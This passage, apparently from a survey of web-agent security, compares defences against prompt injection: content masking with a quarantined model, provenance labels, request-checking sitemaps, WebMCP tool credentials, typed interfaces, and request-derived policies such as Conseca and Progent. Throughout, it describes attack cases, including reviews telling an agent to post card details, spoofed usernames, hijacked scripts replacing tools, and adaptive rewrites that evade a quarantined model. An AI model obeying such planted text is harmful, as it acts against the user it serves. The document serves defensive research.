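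Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text enters a model's input can control its output completely. This worst-case assumption is sensible for designing a defence, but it does not prove that every model will yield to such an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more limited objection that nobody can prove a policy-writing model will consistently produce the intended policy, because no precise specification exists for such a model. Conventional enforcement code behaves predictably, and engineers can in principle verify it against a precise specification.

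A missing proof supports only a weaker form of premise 4, which is that nobody can rule out that the attacker's text will influence the result. It does not show that an attack will succeed. The conclusion therefore weakens to the claim that no policy both covers the web and is guaranteed to be independent of the attacker.

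## Marking untrusted parts of a page by hand

Untrusted Content Masking, a system built by Nikolić and colleagues at ETH Zurich and other institutions, requires people to mark only the parts of a page that hold text or images the site's owner cannot vouch for. The system hides those parts before the agent sees the page. Untrusted content includes reviews, comments, advertisements and material that the owner fetched from elsewhere, such as a partner's listings, even when it arrives from the owner's own server.

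The main version of the design assumes an honest site owner who marks the untrusted parts of a page. For sites where nobody has done this, the same paper tests marking them automatically.

### From marks to placeholders

A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out elements of a page by their tag, class or other attributes. Web designers normally use selectors to set fonts and colours. In Alice's shop, the selector ".review-text" would match every element with the class "review-text", so one selector could cover every review on every product page.

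Masking then works as follows:

1. The owner's marks identify the untrusted elements. In the HTML, each one carries the attribute data-untrusted="true".
2. When the page loads, a script hides the content of every marked element and puts a placeholder there, with an identifier such as "review:3".
3. The script keeps watching the page and masks any marked element that appears later.
4. The agent receives a screenshot of the masked page. It sees the layout and all the unmarked text, but only placeholders where strangers have written.

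If a hidden element is a link or a button, the agent can still click its placeholder. The click works as usual but does not reveal the text.

### Questions with a fixed type of answer

When a task depends on hidden text, the agent can question a quarantined model, a separate language model that reads one hidden element at a time and cannot act on the page. The agent names the element, writes a question in plain language and chooses the type of answer, which can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a fixed list. For a number, the agent must also set a minimum and a maximum. A list can have at most ten options, and the agent can query each element at most five times per task.

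The quarantined model writes at least one sentence of reasoning, then its answer. The software discards the reasoning and, if the answer has the right type, passes the answer to the agent.

Suppose a forum post tells readers that their session has expired and that they must log in again at an attacker's site. The agent asks the quarantined model whether the post reports a memory leak. Even if the post takes complete control of that model, the agent can receive only a yes or a no, and the software would reject a sentence about logging in. If the agent instead asks for a choice from a fixed list, the attacker can select only among options the agent wrote. An agent could still rebuild a hidden message by asking for it letter by letter. Nikolić and colleagues instruct it not to, and the limits on queries and options make doing so impractical.

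This procedure does not ensure that the answer is true. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain any answer of the right type, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for ways to exploit this on GitLab. Most of the attacks it found only made tasks fail, for example by reporting that an action had not worked, but two affected security.

In one attack, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent cannot read the project names, so it goes down the list, checks whether each project is "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. An attacker whose project comes earlier in the list could obtain a false yes, and the agent would invite Marko to the wrong project. In the other attack, the user wants to give "stefan01" access to a project. The attacker registers a username that begins with "stefan" and is long enough to mislead the quarantined model, and the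 agent adds the attacker instead. This attack is harder because the attacker has to guess both the task and the search term.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates before choosing one, and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. This would expose both attacks because the genuine project or user is also on the list, but it would not help if the genuine one were missing.

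### The bow tie under masking

If Alice has named the tie she wants and the shop's owner writes the product pages, masking barely affects her purchase. The agent sees the tie, its price and the purchase button, with placeholders where the reviews would be. It places the order without calling the quarantined model, and it never sees Eve's instruction to post Alice's card details.

However, masking limits only what the agent sees and leaves its ambient authority unchanged. If the owner forgets to mark the reviews, the agent will read Eve's text while holding all of Alice's permissions.

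When Alice asks for a tie whose clasp customers describe as sturdy, the agent has to use the reviews. It can have the quarantined model check whether each review calls the clasp sturdy, then count the answers. Suppose Eve's tie has ten reviews, two of which she wrote. The model reads each review in a fresh context, so an instruction in one of her reviews to report every review as positive affects only the answer for that review. Two false answers could still decide a close comparison between ties, and if the tie had only her two reviews, Eve would control the whole count. But she could do as much damage by lying about the clasp, so the injection gives her little advantage over an ordinary fake review.

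A marketplace is harder, because sellers write the listings. On Booking.com, for example, Nikolić and colleagues count hotel names, descriptions and photographs as untrusted. If the bow-tie shop were a marketplace marked the same way, placeholders would hide the names of the ties, and the agent would have to find the right one by asking yes-or-no questions. Eve could list a different tie and write a description that gets a false yes, and Alice's agent would buy it. The "dotfiles" example has the same weakness.

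### Results with handmade marks

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites for their first experiment, including a bank, a shop, a forum and an email service, with ten tasks for each. Half the tasks, such as sorting products by name, needed only trusted content. The others, such as finding how much the user had sent to a particular person, needed hidden text. They ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each, with and without masking.

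Masking did not reduce utility in either group of tasks. The median cost of a task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the cost without masking, and the increase was larger when the agent had to consult the quarantined model. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. The researchers attribute this to less clutter on the page, which led agents, for example, to use a filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

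On these sites the marks were complete, because the researchers had designed every page themselves. For a more realistic test, they ran the original GitLab software behind a proxy, a program that added their handmade marks to each page on its way to the browser. They used 41 kinds of task from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents.

The agents solved most of these tasks, but they declared four kinds unsolvable under masking, all of which required free text from a hidden element. One asked for the name of the person who had contributed most to a project, which can't be expressed as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The researchers added a fallback that lets the quarantined model return text if the user approves it. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can edit or reject the answer. With this fallback, the agents did as well as they had without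 masking. Its security depends on the user noticing a malicious answer, but users may approve answers out of habit, as they do with permission prompts.

None of these pages contained an attack, so the researchers tested attacks with WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in GitLab issues. Its twelve attacker goals include deleting a project and adding the attacker's key to the user's account. Because the original attacks no longer worked on recent models, the researchers strengthened them. The agent could originally post its comment without reading the issue, so they changed the task to make it read the issue and choose its comment based on whether the text mentioned critical data loss. They also had a language model rewrite the injections over several attempts, which produced new versions of three of them.

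About two of the twelve attacks (17%) succeeded against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark's own defence, which works through the agent's prompt, reduced this to 8%. With masking, no attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all its ordinary tasks.

With so few attacks, the difference between 17% and 8% could easily be chance. The zero is more reliable because, by design, the agent never reads the injection if the marks are complete. But the test did not measure false answers from the quarantined model. An attacker who convinced that model that an issue mentioned critical data loss would make the agent post the wrong comment, and this would not count as a successful attack under any of the twelve goals.

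### How much there is to mark

Nikolić and colleagues marked the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 selectors for each site. Large sites produce many pages from a small set of templates, so the work depends on the number of templates. A site's developers also already know which components display text written by strangers.

The total also depends on how many sites need marks. The estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all web traffic comes from *The Web unpacked* (Xavier, 2024), which used data from the analytics company SimilarWeb on monthly visits to the 254,661 most visited domains from August to October 2023. To estimate visits to the rest of the web, Xavier fitted a curve to the measured traffic and extended it to all 354 million registered domains. The result is sensitive to the slope of that curve. At the most conservative slope,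 about 63,000 domains receive half of all visits, although Xavier considers the lower estimate more likely.

If 15 to 30 selectors per site were typical, these figures would imply the following amounts of work:

| Share of visits to cover | Domains to mark | Selectors to write |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, best estimate | 2,938 | 44,000 to 88,000 |
| 50%, conservative estimate | 62,621 | 0.9 to 1.9 million |
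| 80%, best estimate | 254,661 | 3.8 to 7.6 million |

A browser company could pay people to write the selectors in the first row, but the last row would probably require site owners' cooperation. Data from Google's Chrome browser suggest that traffic is even more concentrated. According to *crux top lists*, a repository of Chrome's website rankings that draws on a study by Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), the top 1,000 sites account for about half of all page loads, the top 10,000 for 70% and the top 100,000 for 87%.

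These figures measure which sites people visit, and people may send agents to different ones. Search engines are the most popular category in Xavier's data, followed by news, streaming, social networks and pornography. Google.com alone receives 11% of all visits. Someone who wants a bow tie may start at a search engine and end up at a small shop that isn't on any list of popular sites.

Marking untrusted regions is also much less work than recording what each part of a page is for. To check the labels in their system, Villa and Tan had an expert annotate page views from the WebArena sites. Deciding who owned each element and what the agent could do with it took the expert about an hour per page view and 20 hours in total. This suggests that people would struggle to write permissions for individual elements across even a few large sites. It doesn't show that masking is impractical, because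 marking regions is a coarser task and one selector covers many pages.

### How marks go missing

A selector works only as long as the page keeps the names it refers to. If Alice's shop changed the class "review-text" to "customer-review" in a redesign, the old selector would match nothing and every review would become visible to the agent. No error would appear, and human visitors would notice no difference. Some sites make this problem worse by using class names with no evident meaning, such as "ss133neaa" on Booking.com. A site's owner can avoid most of this trouble by writing the mark into the review template, where it stays through such changes, but an outsider who maintains selectors for the site can't do this.

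Third-party scripts are harder to deal with. An owner can mark the box reserved for an advertisement, and masking will hide whatever a script writes there. But a script that runs in the shop's own page can write anywhere on it, including next to the checkout button. Iqbal raised this objection to labelling by owners, citing a finding that about half of websites display content they did not load themselves, because third parties bring in other third parties.

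Site owners might also have reasons to place marks badly. In November 2025, a group at the W3C, which develops web standards, discussed whether sites should label content for agents. The draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record an objection from a participant speaking as a publisher's developer, who said that a publisher that did not want agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant suggested that a shop could mark its real price as unsafe and offer agents a higher one. Neither owner would have to write an injection, but the publisher's marks would expose the agent to any injection an advertiser wrote.

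A shop that wants orders from agents has the opposite incentive. OpenAI already asks site owners to add descriptions of page elements like those that screen readers use, so that Atlas can operate their pages more reliably. Nikolić and colleagues expect that site owners could add trust labels as part of the same work.

### The precedent of Content Security Policy

Nikolić and colleagues compare their marks to Content Security Policy (CSP), the rules a site sends with a page to tell the browser which scripts and other content the page may load. CSP also depends on site owners doing voluntary work that visitors never see, so its history gives some idea of how quickly the marks might spread.

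Researchers described CSP in 2010, and about four in five sites still have no policy, although adoption is growing quickly. One early study, summarised in *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), followed the million most popular sites for 16 months and found only 815 that enforced a policy. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) reports that 1,365 sites had a policy in 2015, 79,549 in 2022 and 170,057 in June 2026, which was 21% of the sites that responded. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, puts the share at 21.9%, up from 18.5% a year earlier.

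Many policies are also weak. One of CSP's main purposes is to stop scripts that attackers insert into a page, but a setting called "unsafe-inline" usually lets them run. HTTP Archive found this setting in 92% of policies that contain rules about scripts. Helme found it in 46.8% of all policies, a lower share because many sites use CSP only for other purposes, such as preventing other sites from framing their pages. Site owners cannot always avoid the setting. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an experiment by Steffens and colleagues in which 86% of sites could not have used CSP without it, because JavaScript on their pages added code that a stricter policy would block.

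The comparison with CSP is imperfect because a strict CSP can break a page for every visitor, whereas a trust label changes only what agents see. Adding a label is therefore less risky for the owner, but owners also get less feedback, since nobody complains when a label is missing. As with CSP, counting the sites that use labels could therefore make the web look better protected than it is.

Labels could spread faster if a few large companies added them by default. Helme found that 289,021 sites send a header for reporting errors, about 97% of them through Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites and turns the feature on automatically. If the makers of popular shop software marked the reviews in their standard templates, many small shops would have labels without doing anything, although the labels would not cover text that third-party scripts add.

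### What to do with unmarked content

Masking hides only the content that someone has marked, so a missing mark exposes the agent to attack. The opposite rule would hide all unmarked content, so on a site without any marks the agent would see neither the reviews nor the purchase button.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, propose a compromise called gradual annotation. Their system controls agents that use named tools, and it tracks where data came from. Each piece of data has a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read it and t is its level of trust, for example "suspicious" or "trusted". When the agent combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result has the label

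(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Only people who may read both pieces can read the result, and it is no more trustworthy than the less trusted piece.

Data from a tool that nobody has labelled counts as "unknown", which is not a level between suspicious and trusted. The system lists the source as unresolved and lets the agent continue. When the agent attempts a sensitive action whose rule depends on the missing label, the system looks for a "cast", a procedure that an administrator has approved for labelling such data. The administrator also sets the most permissive label each cast may assign. If no cast applies, the system blocks the action.

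Kravchenko and colleagues prove that gradual annotation is safe if no cast ever assigns a more permissive label than a complete annotation would. Under that condition, missing labels can make tasks fail, but they cannot let through an action that complete labels would have blocked.

In an unmarked shop, the rule would let Alice's agent search, open product pages and compare ties. When it tried to place the order, the system would find that the agent had read text of unknown origin. A cast might label all text from that shop as suspicious, and the order would then fail the check. APPA also lets a person approve a single action exactly as the agent has proposed it, so Alice could approve the purchase of one bow tie at the stated price. Her approval would not cover later actions, so if Eve's text led the agent to try to change Alice's password, the system would have to ask her again. On unmarked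 sites, Alice would lose some convenience but keep most of the protection if she read the requests.

APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted material. The copy returns only values in a format fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity level, much like the quarantined model's answers. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked copy could return a false value in that format. Whoever runs the system must decide whether to treat such values as trusted.

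In their tests with three language models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs of the full system. The agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The runs repeated 44 task designs, so they cover much less variety than 1,320 different tasks would. The agents also used named tools, and someone had declared in advance what each tool does and which actions need a check. On a website, the system would first have to recognise which click places the order.

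## Mapping a site's functions to named actions

When Alice's agent clicks the button that places her order, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and there is no order until the server receives it. Meng and colleagues' system, CELLMATE, therefore uses a browser extension that lets the agent click anything and checks the requests that follow, which avoids having to interpret clicks. Pressing the order button with a mouse click or the Enter key produces the same request, so one rule covers both.

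The requests use HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and websites communicate. Each request has an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. A program can recognise an order from its address and method if someone has recorded what they mean. Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish such a record, which they call an agent sitemap, naming every request that matters for security.

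### An entry for placing an order

In the researchers' example for Amazon, the entry for placing an order contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | PlaceOrder |
| Meaning | submits the final purchase request |
| Method | POST |
| Address on the site | `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` |
| Argument | totalAmount, a number |
| Source of the argument | a line in the order summary on the checkout page |

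The asterisks stand for parts of the address that vary between orders. The last two rows are needed because Amazon shows the total only on the checkout page, which the browser discards before it sends the order. The extension therefore watches the total while the page is open and keeps the latest value.

A policy can now refer to the action by name. The rule that caps the price applies to PlaceOrder and runs a short function with one test:

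totalAmount ≤ maxAmount

For Alice's task, maxAmount is 50. A language model picks the rules and fills in such values from her request, and Alice confirms the result before the agent starts. The model chose the correct rules and values for most of the researchers' test tasks. In this example, the rule is slightly looser than Alice's request, because she asked for an order of less than 50 dollars and the rule would allow one of exactly 50.

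### A permitted order and a blocked one

Suppose Alice's shop publishes an entry like Amazon's, and the bow tie costs 42 dollars with delivery.

1. The agent clicks the order button.
2. The browser prepares a POST request to the order address, and the extension intercepts it.
3. The extension looks up the address in a table it built from Alice's policy. The table directs it to run the price function.
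4. The function compares 42, the last total on the checkout page, with 50. The test succeeds, so the extension releases the request and the shop receives the order.

If one of Eve's reviews leads the agent to choose a silk tie for $68, the first three steps are the same, but the test then fails and the extension blocks the request before it reaches the shop.

The extension would also block the reply that Eve asked for in her original review. The agent could type Alice's card details and click the button, but posting a reply is a different action in the sitemap, and Alice's policy does not allow it.

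The price check works only if the saved total is current. An agent could raise the quantity from one tie to three and place the order before the page showed the new total. To prevent this, Meng and colleagues added a program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. They acknowledge that a full guarantee requires support from the site. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button until the new total is ready.

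The extension can also count requests, so a policy can allow one order below the limit and block a second. Only the price in this check depends on what the page displays. Eve cannot change it by posting a review, because the entry points to the shop's own order summary, but a third-party script that can rewrite the checkout page might be able to change it.

### Twelve attacks on GitLab

Meng and colleagues tested the blocking on GitLab with two user tasks from the WASP benchmark, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. The benchmark's own injections were again too weak for a useful test. Fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 model, and fewer than 7% succeeded against each of the other models.

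They therefore left the model out and wrote 12 scripts, one for each of the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project. Each script behaved like an agent that an attacker fully controls. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks.

Testing only 12 attacks matters less here than it would for a defence that relies on a model's judgement, because ordinary code makes the decision. A request that the policy forbids should fail every time, however persuasive the injection. The selection of attacks is a bigger limitation, because all 12 goals required a forbidden request. The researchers left out the benchmark's attacks on Reddit, in which the agent posts phishing links or abuse, because posting is a legitimate action there and only the content is harmful.

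The result is good evidence that the extension enforces a policy correctly on one site, using a map its designers wrote. It doesn't show how often real attackers would stay within the policy. The researchers also report no utility figure, so the extension might sometimes block requests that an honest agent needs.

In a separate test, a script made 11 page visits on GitLab, which took 13.93 seconds without the extension. The extension added 7.25% to that time with 100 entries in the sitemap, 10.1% with 200, and 15% with 300. A user would hardly notice, since the agent usually spends much longer waiting for its language model.

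### The work of mapping a site

GitLab is convenient to map because its code is public and its web framework, Ruby on Rails, uses a list of routes to connect each address to the code that handles it. Meng and colleagues used these routes to map 51 operations on projects by hand. They cite GitLab's documentation as listing roughly 190 REST interfaces, addresses that other programs can use to read or change data.

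Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, count 1,028 such interfaces in GitLab. The two counts probably use different units, since one documented interface can cover several operations. On the higher count, 51 operations would be about 5% of the total. A complete map could also be slow. If the delay kept growing at the measured rate, 1,028 entries would add about six seconds to the 14-second test, although a faster table search might avoid this.

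Someone who maps only a site's documented interfaces can also miss functions. For example, GitLab users can generate a token for reading project news by RSS on the website, but no REST interface offers this.

A map's authors also have to revise it whenever developers add an address, change what a request can do or move an existing function. References to parts of the page break even more easily. The Amazon entry finds the total by taking the fourth line of the order summary, so a new line for a discount could make the extension read the wrong number. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers attach a permanent identifier to the total instead.

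The scheme does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use to keep a connection open so that the page and the server can exchange messages without a new request each time. These messages often have a private or binary format that the extension cannot interpret, and the researchers leave them to future work. If a site saved changes this way, an agent could alter data without sending any request the extension would recognise.

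Gaps in the map are more serious because they fail open. The extension blocks requests to unrelated sites by default, but Meng and colleagues accept that on a mapped site, an incomplete or incorrect sitemap leaves the user no better off than without CELLMATE. They argue that this adds no new risk. That is true compared with having no protection, but failing open departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing any action that no rule permits. If Alice's shop added a way to change the delivery address and nobody mapped it, a hijacked agent could use it.

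Blocking every unlisted request would close such gaps, but pages send many requests unrelated to the user's actions, such as those for images. The policy would need an entry for each, or the page might stop working. The researchers' Amazon policy already lists four groups of outside servers that the page may contact, including Amazon's advertising servers.

### Who would write the maps

Meng and colleagues expect the mapping to be done by each site's developers and security staff, who know what every request does and already write documentation and access rules. The researchers compare the effort to documenting a programming interface. They also argue that a shop has an incentive to do the mapping, because customers will be more willing to send agents to a site that limits what a hijacked agent can do.

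Site owners had similar knowledge and incentives to adopt Content Security Policy, yet about four in five sites still do not use it. Meng and colleagues suggest that trusted outsiders could write the sitemaps instead, as the volunteers behind EasyList write rules for blocking advertisements. EasyList is an encouraging precedent for covering many sites, but omissions from a sitemap are more dangerous. A missing EasyList rule lets an advertisement through, whereas a missing sitemap entry can let a hijacked agent change an account. Outsiders also cannot read the server code of most shops, so they would have to work out what each request does by watching traffic.

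The researchers also propose generating the maps. Sites built with the same framework, such as Django or Flask, share a structure, so one generator could serve many of them. It would read the site's code and not its pages, so Eve's reviews could not influence the result. This would avoid the dilemma for any site that ran the generator, but the researchers have not built one, and somebody with access to the code would still have to run it.

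The shortage of maps already affects research. Chow and colleagues could not compare their system with CELLMATE on the WebArena benchmark without writing new policies, because the published version of CELLMATE has none for the benchmark's tasks.

### Sites that declare their own tools

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a page offer named tools to agents. A shop could register a tool called add_to_cart, with a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The agent would call the tool with a product number instead of looking for a button. Developers can define simple tools by adding information to an HTML form and more complex ones in JavaScript. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an existing standard for connecting models to tools.

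The site can also describe each tool's risks. In *WebMCP tool security*, updated in September 2026, Google Chrome (2026) asks developers to mark tools that only read data, tools with serious consequences such as payments, and tools that return text from strangers. A least-privilege policy needs information about what an action does and which content is untrusted, and these marks could supply both.

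WebMCP is still at an early stage. The draft specification, the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has editors from Google and Microsoft but is not a W3C standard or on the formal track to become one. Google Chrome's *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) announced an origin trial, a public test of an unfinished browser feature, starting with Chrome 149. According to the announcement, consumer brands were already experimenting with WebMCP and Gemini in Chrome would support it "soon". Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists an Edge trial that expires on 17 November 2026.

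There is little evidence of actual use. *What Is WebMCP?*, a page on a tool directory, lists the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting the feature. *WebMCP in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor MCP Playground, heads its section on adoption "A Standard Without Users". Neither is strong evidence, and there seems to be no reliable count of participating sites.

A site with a full set of tools still has ordinary buttons, so an agent that can both call tools and click could get around a policy that covered only the tools. To enforce the policy, the browser would have to stop the agent from clicking or, like CELLMATE, check the requests that the clicks produce.

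### Malicious descriptions and outputs

*Agent security considerations for WebMCP* (Google Chrome, June 2026) warns of two attacks. In the first, a site hides instructions to the agent in a tool's name, description or parameters. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides for Microsoft, had already given the example of a weather tool whose name included an instruction to reveal the user's location. In the second attack, a legitimate tool returns text that a stranger wrote. If Alice's shop offered a tool for reading reviews, the tool would pass Eve's instructions to the agent just as the page does.

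The guidance recommends that agents follow fixed limits by rejecting very long outputs, interacting only with sites relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm actions when needed. It also recommends less certain measures, such as marking untrusted text for the model, scanning it for injections and having a second model compare each planned call with the user's request.

Agent developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. This default is sensible for honest sites, but an attacker can label a malicious tool as read-only.

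### What WebMCP-Phalanx fixes

An honest shop can end up with malicious tools through the scripts it loads from other companies. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has compromised an advertising or analytics script on a page. The script runs under the shop's origin, so the browser gives it the same access to WebMCP as the shop's own code. It can register its own tools and remove or replace the shop's. In the paper's tests, removal and replacement succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts.

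The first defence gives a script a credential when it registers a tool, and any later attempt to change or remove the tool must present that credential. With this defence in place, removal and replacement attacks never succeeded.

The credential protects a tool from other scripts but does not show whose script registered it. The advertising script receives valid credentials for its own tools, just as the shop does. If it loads first, it can also take the name "checkout" before the shop does. Lee and colleagues conclude that browsers would have to record which script registered each tool, and that sites would have to declare which scripts they trust.

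The second defence is a quarantined model that reads tool descriptions and outputs but cannot call tools. Content that passes its inspection goes to another model that can. The researchers compared this arrangement with weaker ones by hiding instructions either in a tool's description or in the text it returned:

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through outputs |
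|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels from the browser | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Removal of text by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels made almost no difference because the malicious tools had valid credentials. The quarantined model did much better, but two attacks succeeded because the agent called a tool based on its name before the inspection had finished.

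A stronger attacker exploited the same weakness. Lee and colleagues gave this attacker the quarantined model's instructions and told it whether each attempt had worked. It got past the defence in 15 of 16 cases, usually after one rewrite, by moving the lure from the description to a tool name that suited the task. The researchers propose delaying every call until the system has checked all the tool names and descriptions.

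Their software also only imitates protections that a real browser would have to build in. The credential is ordinary code and does not depend on a tool's description. The second defence, however, depends on the attacker's text, so it has the weakness that the dilemma implies for any program that reads the page.

### Typed interfaces written in advance

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should work through typed site interfaces, which are lists of functions much like the typed actions that Jiang and colleagues proposed. Either the site or the agent's developer could write these interfaces. A product search function might take a phrase and return names and prices. Fixed code would run the search by either querying the site's API or operating the page in a browser, so the model would never decide where to click.

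The functions need the right level of detail. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a single checkout function has to expose the choices of delivery and payment. If it made these choices silently, Alice's policy could not control where the parcel goes.

A typed interface does not stop an injection by itself. An agent that Alice has asked only to summarise reviews could read Eve's instructions in them and then call the function that adds a tie to the basket, which would be a valid call. Piet and colleagues therefore have the agent write a complete program before it sees any content from the site. Eve's text can still change a value in the program, such as which tie ranks highest, but it cannot add a new call.

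The researchers examined all 860 tasks in WebArena by hand and judged that every one could be written this way if complete interfaces existed. The existing interfaces are far from complete. For example, the 16 REST interfaces of the benchmark's forum are enough for only 33% of its tasks.

Chow and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Baya, and wrote the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand. They could not rely on the official documentation. For example, the shop's documentation described product options as optional, but adding clothing to the basket failed unless the program specified a size and colour. Where a site had no programming interface for a function, they wrote code to operate the page.

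Across three models and 581 tasks, Baya completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had the same interfaces but chose each step as it went, and 55.1% for one that used only the browser. In tests with injections from WASP, no attack influenced Baya's actions, while 16.2% influenced the agent with the same interfaces and 25.5% influenced the browser-only agent, though these attacks rarely reached their final goal. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the agent with the same interfaces, and cost twice as much. These figures leave out the work of writing and maintaining the interfaces.

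The three approaches differ in what happens when someone forgets an operation:

| Approach | Who names the actions | If an operation is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sitemap | the site or trusted outsiders | the agent can use it unchecked |
| WebMCP | the site and any script running in its pages | an agent that can click can still use it |
| Typed interface | the agent's developer or the site | the agent cannot use it |

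A typed interface is therefore the safest of the three when it is incomplete, but tasks that need a missing function fail. Baya can correct a program that misuses a function, but it cannot supply a missing one.

Language models could write the interfaces much faster than people can, but a model that explores a live site to do this will read strangers' text. Piet and colleagues warn that an instruction planted in that text could make the model produce a function for reading reviews that also sends data to an attacker. Every later task that used the function would be compromised, even if the agent planned the task without seeing the page. They suggest working from the site's source code or from traffic recorded on test accounts, checking automatically that each function does only what it declares, and having a person audit it before agents use it. Chow and colleagues add that the exploring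 model should use an account with as few permissions as possible. Making such checks work across many sites and keeping them valid as the sites change is still an open problem.

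## Policies written from the user's request alone

Eve cannot edit what Alice types to her agent. If a program derives the policy from Alice's request before the agent opens any page, nothing Eve writes in her review on the shop's pages can affect the policy. Premise 2 of the dilemma leaves out the request as a source of knowledge. Several systems already derive policies from the request, though mostly for agents that work through named tools.

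### Conseca: rules with reasons

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, Google, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux computer. The agent issues commands such as send_email, and a separate language model writes a policy for each task.

This policy model receives the user's request, the documentation for the commands, some example policies, and what the researchers call trusted context, which is information the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, trusted context includes the date, the users' email addresses, and the names of files and folders. The policy model never receives the contents of an email or a file. For each command, the model outputs whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why.

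In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy includes these two rules:

| Command | Allowed | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_email | yes | sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" | the task calls for urgent replies to people on the work email list |
| delete_email | no | none | the task does not involve deleting emails |

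Ordinary code then checks every command the agent proposes. If a command breaks a rule, the code blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

No injection can override this code, but the code enforces exactly what the model wrote, including mistakes. Here the reason limits replies to people on a list, but the condition only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so eve@work.com.example.net would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons match the conditions, and developers can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts.

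Trusted context can help the policy model write a narrower policy, but it may also contain text an attacker wrote. If the policy model is given the team's address, it can restrict emails to that address instead of allowing the whole company. However, an email address can be long enough to contain instructions, and an attacker might choose the name of an attachment that the user later saves. The policy is therefore independent of the attacker only if the developer has correctly judged what attackers can write.

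The researchers tested Conseca on 20 tasks, running each five times. On average, an unrestricted agent completed 14.0 tasks and an agent with Conseca completed 12.0. The agent did about as well with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, completing 12.2, but it completed none with a policy that forbade all changes.

They also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. A single planted email is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed, but the test shows an advantage over the fixed policies, which treat forwarding the same way whatever the user asked for.

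That exception also shows a limit of the approach. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the policy model cannot determine which permissions the task needs because it cannot read the email. It must either guess and grant broad permissions or block actions the user wanted. Kim and colleagues' example of following an installation guide from the web has the same problem.

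### Progent: policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a language model, which reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Code blocks any call that no rule allows. Unlike Conseca, Progent can revise the policy after the agent has read untrusted content.

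The researchers show why this might be necessary with an example in which a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from alice@gmail.com. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list involves summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. It now needs permissions that nobody could have derived from the request.

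Progent handles such changes in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether the latest tool call might justify an update. It sees the request and the call, but not the result.
2. If so, a language model reads the result and writes a new policy. An attacker's text can influence it at this point.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the new policy with the current one.

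Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it permits nothing the current policy forbids. Any other update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow.

In the example, adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack requires approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the next update limits messages to that name. This update only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. Even if the model follows the instruction and proposes an update that allows the forwarding, the solver detects the new permission and the update waits for approval.

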